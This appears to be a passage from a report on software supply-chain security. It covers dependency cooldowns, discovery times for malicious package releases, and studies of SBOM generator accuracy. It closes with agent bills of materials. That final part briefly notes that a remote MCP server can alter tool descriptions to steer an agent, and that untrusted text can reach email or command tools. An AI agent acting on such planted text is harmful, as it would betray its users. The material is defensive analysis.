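Tanaka and colleagues measured adoption but did not count the malicious releases that adopters avoided or the fixes that reached them late. They say their results don't establish either three or seven days as the best delay. The July default has probably led more projects to wait than ten months of voluntary adoption did, because it applies to repositories whose maintainers never changed the setting.

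### If everyone waits

As more people wait to update, the objection that attacks may just come to light later if everyone waits becomes stronger. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* also objects on moral grounds that people who haven't set a wait become unpaid testers for those who have. Insanitybit questions the evidence because Woodruff's tally comes from a period when attackers could expect their targets to update quickly. If most targets waited, attackers might write malware that did nothing for its first two weeks.

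Supporters of waiting reply that malicious releases can be discovered without anyone falling victim to them. Security companies can download and examine a release as soon as it appears, and PyPI works with researchers who regularly scan packages and report malware. A commenter in *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* adds that the delay gives maintainers time to notice that someone has stolen their credentials and raise the alarm, no matter who installs first.

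Actual discoveries support both sides:

| Attack | Who raised the alarm | Publication to first alarm | First alarm to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Users, including one whose machine crashed | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min |
| telnyx | Reporters whom PyPI trusts | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min |
| axios | Outside detections and community members | About 40 min | About 2 h 15 min |
| XZ Utils | An engineer who noticed odd processor use | About 5 weeks | Not recorded here |

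The LiteLLM attack best supports the objection. Callum McMahon found the malware because a bug in it crashed his machine, and PyPI then received 13 reports from concerned users. If McMahon's installer had ignored new releases, he would not have been the one to find it. The XZ Utils attack also supports the objection, because Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while investigating unusual processor use during remote logins. Nobody had reported it in the five weeks since its release.

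The telnyx attack fits the reply better. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a pool of trusted reporters, and their reports triggered an automatic quarantine. In the axios case, the first detections came from outside the project within about 40 minutes. Community members also posted public warnings, which the attacker deleted using the maintainer's compromised account. Another project member noticed the deletions, alerted others and contacted npm directly. The commenter had this kind of insider response in mind, and it doesn't require many people to install the release.

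In these three attacks, between about half and three quarters of the time the malicious releases were available came after the first alarm. If everyone waited to update, the first alarm might come later, but the registry would have no reason to take longer to remove the release. Anyone who waits is protected both before and after the alarm.

None of this shows how long discovery would have taken if nobody had installed the releases. Datadog Security Labs, which makes a scanner called GuardDog, says that scanners detect malicious packages only when they have rules for the specific signs an attacker leaves. Code that steals credentials during installation is a familiar pattern, so scanners would probably keep finding most of it quickly. Backdoors like the one in XZ Utils are much harder to recognize, so their discovery would probably be delayed the most if everyone waited to update. A one-week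 wait already fails to stop such attacks.

Universal waiting is also unlikely, because people make exceptions for urgent fixes and install packages by hand, and many installers still have no default wait. Another commenter in the same discussion proposes a more orderly arrangement, in which the registry would hold each release until scanners had examined it, so that nobody would have to be an involuntary tester. But the registry would need a fast route for security fixes, and most of the checking would have to be automatic because PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, not counting new versions of existing ones.

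## Tests of software bills of materials

A waiting period can keep a dangerous version out of a program, whereas an SBOM helps only after that version has been installed. A company can set a rule that stops a release when a scanner finds a match, but by then a malicious package may already have run on the build server.

### From an advisory to a repair

Suppose the SBOM for a developer's copy of Courier contains this entry:

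```
{
  "name": "schema",
  "version": "2.8",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/schema@2.8"
}
```

The last line is a package URL, an identifier that combines the registry, package name and version. A separate part of the SBOM records each package's dependencies and should show that both modelclient and vectorstore require schema. Now an advisory reports a flaw in every version of schema below 2.9.

| Step | What happens with schema | What can go wrong |
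|---|---|---|
| Match | A scanner finds that 2.8 is in the affected range | The SBOM omits schema or gives no version, or the wrong one |
| Locate | The company finds every program whose SBOM lists schema 2.8 | A program has no SBOM, or has one from an older build |
| Assess | A developer checks whether the program can run the faulty code | Irrelevant alerts pile up and nobody checks |
| Trace | The links show which packages require schema, and so whose constraints matter | The SBOM contains no links |
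| Repair | Someone installs schema 2.9 and releases the program again | A constraint excludes 2.9, or nobody is responsible |

If each of the five steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed 59% of the time.

If schema 2.8 were a malicious release, its code would probably have run already, so the developer could skip the assessment but would have to replace any stolen credentials. The date of the SBOM would also matter more, because most of the recent malicious releases were available for only a few hours and an SBOM from the wrong day wouldn't list them.

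### Missing packages and wrong versions

Most tests of SBOMs examine the component list itself. Programs called generators read a project's files and write its SBOM. Common generators include Syft, cdxgen and Trivy, the scanner through which attackers reached LiteLLM in March 2026.

In *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python*, Benedetti, Cofano and colleagues (2024) tested five generators on 1,000 PyPI packages. They fed each SBOM to a vulnerability scanner and compared the alerts with those of pip-audit, which examined a real installation of the same package. With the best generator, cdxgen, on average 17% of the alerts were correct (precision) and the alerts covered 21% of the real vulnerabilities (recall). GitHub's SBOMs did worst, with 6% precision and 8% recall.

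In total, cdxgen's SBOMs led to 978 false alarms and five missed vulnerabilities. So few misses are hard to reconcile with the reported average recall of 21%, unless only about six packages had any vulnerabilities or the researchers scored packages without vulnerabilities in some unusual way. The evidence of false alarms is therefore stronger than the evidence for the paper's conclusion that developers who rely on such tools miss most of the real vulnerabilities.

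The false alarms occurred because the generators had read requirements files that an ordinary install ignores. On average, about 75% of the packages in the SBOMs were not in the real installation. Benedetti and colleagues then built a generator into pip, so that the same resolver chose the packages for both the SBOM and the installation. Precision and recall rose to about 80%, with 47 false alarms. This generator had an advantage in the test because pip also produced the installation used as the correct answer. It would have the same advantage in practice, where an SBOM should match what pip installs.

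cdxgen, too, installs a project's packages in order to list them. If one of them is malicious, generating the SBOM may run the malware.

A more recent test also found large errors in Python. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, installed the dependencies of 200 randomly chosen Python repositories and compared the results with SBOMs from four tools:

| Tool | Listed packages that pip installed | Installed packages that the SBOM listed | Correct version, among packages it got right |
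|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 44.4% | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| GitHub | 33.7% | 57.3% | 21.6% |
| Trivy | 20.3% | 32.3% | 27.4% |
| Syft | 13.2% | 34.1% | 31.0% |

Even the best tool missed a third of the installed packages. Some of the version errors are less serious than they look, because the researchers counted a version range as wrong even if it included the installed version. A range still makes it harder to check for vulnerabilities.

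If an SBOM entry has no exact version, its package URL has none either, and a search of the OSV database returns every advisory published for that package. In an example from Bhuiyan and colleagues, a search for version 77.0.3 of setuptools, a Python build tool, returned two vulnerabilities, while a search without a version returned six. Of the 1,000 Python repositories in their main sample, only 29.9% had a GitHub SBOM with a version for every direct dependency. Where a direct dependency had no version, GitHub also left out all the dependencies it brought in.

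Exact versions matter even more for malicious releases, because usually only one or two versions of a package are affected. *No Edges, No Verdict* (Zięba-Kozarzewski, 2026) searched a large collection of SBOMs for packages with vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The most frequent match by name was an advisory about a few malicious releases of two npm packages. It accounted for 2,186 matches, but none remained when the search also checked the version.

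### What a lock file fixes

Generators do much better when they can read a lock file. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2026), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, used Syft and Trivy to generate SBOMs from the lock files of 2,414 repositories in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. The two tools agreed completely, and every package and version matched the lock file. Because the study used the lock files as the correct answer, this shows that the tools copy them accurately, but not that the lock files match what is running.

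For a Python agent framework, the difficulty is often getting a lock file. Zhou and colleagues tried to create lock files with Poetry for 220 Python projects that had none, and succeeded for 42. They attribute the failures mainly to the variety of Python build tools and suggest uv for projects that Poetry can't handle.

Zhou and colleagues also tested Syft and Trivy on OpenAI's gym, a library for training AI systems by trial and error, which had no lock file. Its requirements file had 15 entries, but the tools listed only the five pinned to exact versions. After the researchers created a lock file, both tools found 32 packages. If the tools treated Courier's requirements list the same way, the SBOM would include only one of its seven dependencies, vectorstore.

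SBOM tools can list different packages for a project even when it has a lock file. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) created fresh lock files for 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. On average, cdxgen listed about 99% of the locked packages in both languages. Syft listed 44% in JavaScript and 100% in Rust, and Trivy listed 33% in JavaScript and 84% in Rust. Syft and Trivy listed fewer JavaScript packages mainly because they leave out many that developers use only for building and testing. Omitting these makes sense when checking for known vulnerabilities, but test packages could also carry malware.

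Without a lock file, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs for every project. An empty SBOM is still a valid file, so a rating that gives credit for having an SBOM, such as LibVulnWatch's, could reward a project whose SBOM lists nothing.

### False alarms from accurate lists

Scanning an accurate SBOM can still produce mostly false alarms. Zhou and colleagues scanned SBOMs from 16 repositories, four in each of four languages, and read the source code to check whether each reported vulnerability applied. They confirmed nine of 113 alerts, a false-alarm rate of 92.0%. In the four Python projects, they confirmed four of 28 alerts, and all four were in one program for organizing music.

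These alerts were false mainly because the projects couldn't reach the flawed code, even though they used the vulnerable versions. In one Ruby project, for example, scanners reported ten vulnerabilities in activesupport, a large general-purpose library. Nearly all concerned web attacks, and the project never loaded the affected parts of the library. Sixteen repositories are too few for a reliable rate for software in general, and the reviewers may have missed unusual routes to a flaw. But even if the true rate were half as high, developers would spend nearly half their checking time on alerts that don't matter.

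Zhou and colleagues propose showing an alert only if the program calls the vulnerable functions. This reduced the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine real ones. It removed 71 of the 104 false alarms, or 68% (the paper gives 61.9%), but almost four in five of the remaining alerts were false.

The check is hard to automate in Python because most advisories for languages other than Go name the affected functions only in prose, if at all. It worked well on 12 Go projects, where it cut 121 alerts to 31, because Go's vulnerability database lists those functions in a machine-readable form.

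### SBOMs without links

A cheaper way to filter alerts is to follow the links in the SBOM and ignore any package that has no path from the main program. But many SBOMs lack the links. Zięba-Kozarzewski examined 78,612 SBOMs that people or automated tools had placed in public code repositories, of which 77,092 were readable. A single automated system, which ran several generators on public projects in 2022, had produced nearly half of the collection, so the paper also gives results without its files:

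| Links between packages | All readable SBOMs | Without the bulk system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 42.3% |
| Present, but most components have no links | 8.8% | 11.4% |
| Present for at least half of the components | 38.3% | 46.3% |

With or without the bulk system, more than half of the SBOMs were of little use for tracing a transitive dependency. A developer with such an SBOM for Courier would see schema 2.8 on the list but not that modelclient and vectorstore require it. They would have to rebuild the dependency tree with pip to learn which packages' constraints matter, so the SBOM would save them little work.

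Even the bottom row overstates how many SBOMs can trace a package. In this collection, every link in the SBOMs from Microsoft's tool runs straight from the main program to a package. These SBOMs count as connected, but they don't show which direct dependency brought in a transitive one. Microsoft's tool may therefore be a poor choice for tracing Python packages, even though it did best at listing them in Bhuiyan and colleagues' test.

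A filter that treats a missing link as proof of safety can hide serious flaws. Such a filter would typically discard 96% of the components in SBOMs that have too few links for it to work. In the whole collection, the discarded components contained 29 different vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, across 1,901 SBOMs. Zięba-Kozarzewski also tried the filter in a scoring system with 18 SBOMs, where it suppressed 5 of 14 such vulnerabilities, including the Log4j flaw of 2021. All five were in one deliberately vulnerable demonstration program, so the test illustrates how the error happens but doesn't measure its frequency. The proposed remedy is to treat a missing link as "unknown", which is safer but brings back many of the false alarms.

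### Who publishes SBOMs and who uses them

Few open-source projects keep an SBOM where users can find it. *Policy-Driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (Novikov, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) searched the code and release files of 26,823 repositories, most of them popular. Excluding SBOMs that served only as test data or research material, it found 620 SBOMs in 152 repositories, about 0.6% of the sample. Only 21 came from Python projects. Some of the other projects may provide SBOMs elsewhere, and GitHub can generate one on request for many repositories.

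The 620 SBOMs listed packages with an average of 7.6 known vulnerabilities per file, which shows that publishing an SBOM doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. The average doesn't show whether SBOMs help, because some of the flaws may have become public after the projects wrote the files, and Novikov and colleagues had no comparison group of similar projects without SBOMs.

They also rated the files as good, with an average score of 7.1 out of 10 from an automated tool. However, a good score is weak evidence that an SBOM is useful for tracing, because in Zięba-Kozarzewski's collection the same tool gave SBOMs without links a median score of 6.4 and well-connected ones a median of 6.5.

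*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) reports a one-day discussion in which 12 practitioners from nine companies described practical problems with the SBOMs that companies receive. The participants said that companies demand SBOMs from their suppliers mostly to comply with government rules. They also said that most suppliers provide an SBOM only on request, which makes it hard to feed into an automated system, and that some provide one for the original product but not for its updates. In the example of schema 2.8, an SBOM from before an update could list a version that the customer no longer runs.

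Customers also had trouble trusting suppliers' SBOMs, because they could check one only by taking the software apart, and nobody at the meeting had found a sustainable way to do that. One participant said that running their own scanner was sometimes better than relying on the SBOM. When customers contacted suppliers about a vulnerable package, the suppliers often replied that attackers couldn't reach the flaw. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the suppliers may often have been right.

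Most of the same participants thought their companies were better prepared than during the Log4j or XZ Utils incidents, because they now monitored SBOMs continuously. The evidence comes from interviews with a small group that has a special interest in supply-chain security. It helps identify what goes wrong, but it can't show how common each problem is or whether the companies would actually respond faster.

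Measuring that would require comparing repair times or incidents with and without SBOMs, and no study seems to have done this. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, found that several papers mention the role of SBOMs in handling vulnerabilities without analyzing it in detail. Novikov and colleagues write that organizations with an SBOM could quickly check whether they used the vulnerable Log4j version, which is plausible, but they cite no measured times.

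Companies that sell SBOM tools have a financial interest in reporting faster repairs. A vendor's figure would be convincing only if it came from a study that compared similar teams facing the same advisories and measured the time until each team was running the fixed version. Teams that buy these tools may already focus more on security, as may teams that adopt an update bot, so a simple comparison between customers and non-customers would probably overstate the tool's effect.

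### What publishers have to provide

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require SBOMs for software products on the EU market from December 2027, according to Prado and colleagues. Zięba-Kozarzewski notes that the SBOM must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies and that the act doesn't list links among the required fields. A company that sells an agent product in the EU would need an SBOM. Volunteers who give away a framework non-commercially probably wouldn't, although companies that build on the framework may ask them for one.

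The minimum requirement to list top-level dependencies is low for agent frameworks. An SBOM listing only the direct dependencies of Microsoft's agent-framework 1.11.0 would have had one entry, for the core package and its extras. It could meet the minimum without naming any of the outside packages that a user installs.

US guidance recommends more but doesn't itself impose a duty on framework publishers. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. It replaces a US list from 2021 and applies to all software, including open-source and AI software, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*. The new fields include a hash for each component and the stage of development at which the SBOM was generated. Publishers are most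 likely to face these requirements from customers.

Common tools can't yet provide everything on the list. In Prado and colleagues' test, cdxgen recorded hashes for about 98% of components, while Syft and Trivy recorded none. None of the three recorded a supplier for any package, although the 2021 list already required it. Suppliers were also missing from all 10,000 GitHub SBOMs that Bhuiyan and colleagues examined. Users therefore can't learn from these SBOMs how many separate publishers they are trusting.

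### What an SBOM leaves out of an agent

Suppose a developer uses Courier to build an agent that reads customers' messages and replies by email. A perfect SBOM would list Courier and its seven dependencies. It would not record which model the agent uses, what its instructions are, or whether a person must approve each email.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an agent bill of materials that also lists models, prompts, stored memory and tool servers. Some of these parts are hard to identify exactly. A package's name, version and hash identify its exact code, but users of closed models can't compute a hash of the model, so they have to trust the provider's label.

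*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that an MCP tool server gives the agent tool names and written descriptions, which affect what the agent decides to do. If someone else runs the server, they could change a description without changing any package on the developer's machine, so a scanner that compares package versions would not detect the change. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) would also record the agent's permissions, including its credentials and the actions that need approval. After a malicious release, that record could help a developer work out which credentials to replace.

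In May 2026, CISA and its G7 partners published a voluntary list of SBOM elements for AI systems that covers models and datasets as well as software, according to CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026).

*AgentFlow* includes one of the larger tests of an agent bill of materials. Its software reads an agent program's source code and lists the agents, models, prompts, tools and memory, and the links between them. The researchers ran it on 100 Python projects, 20 for each of five frameworks, including LangChain and CrewAI. It completed 98 and found 2,295 components and 1,008 links. Three existing tools found between 141 and 3,615 components on the same projects. The tool that found 3,615 reported mainly models and software packages, and no links.

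The comparison measures how much each tool lists, and a longer list isn't necessarily more accurate. Two of the researchers checked AgentFlow's bills against the source code, but the paper doesn't report an error rate.

In a separate security test, the researchers used the same underlying analysis to look for places where untrusted text could reach a powerful tool, such as one that sends email or runs commands. The analysis reported such risks in 238 of 5,399 projects. The researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and found that 73 were correct. They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. This suggests that the analysis can find real weaknesses in agent programs. But the researchers didn't follow any teams that used the bills, so the results don't show whether an agent bill of materials prevents attacks or speeds up repairs.

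AgentFlow generates its bill of materials from source code, so the bill, like an ordinary SBOM, misses any package that an agent installs while running. To find such a package later, the developer would need a log of what the agent installed, with exact versions and times.
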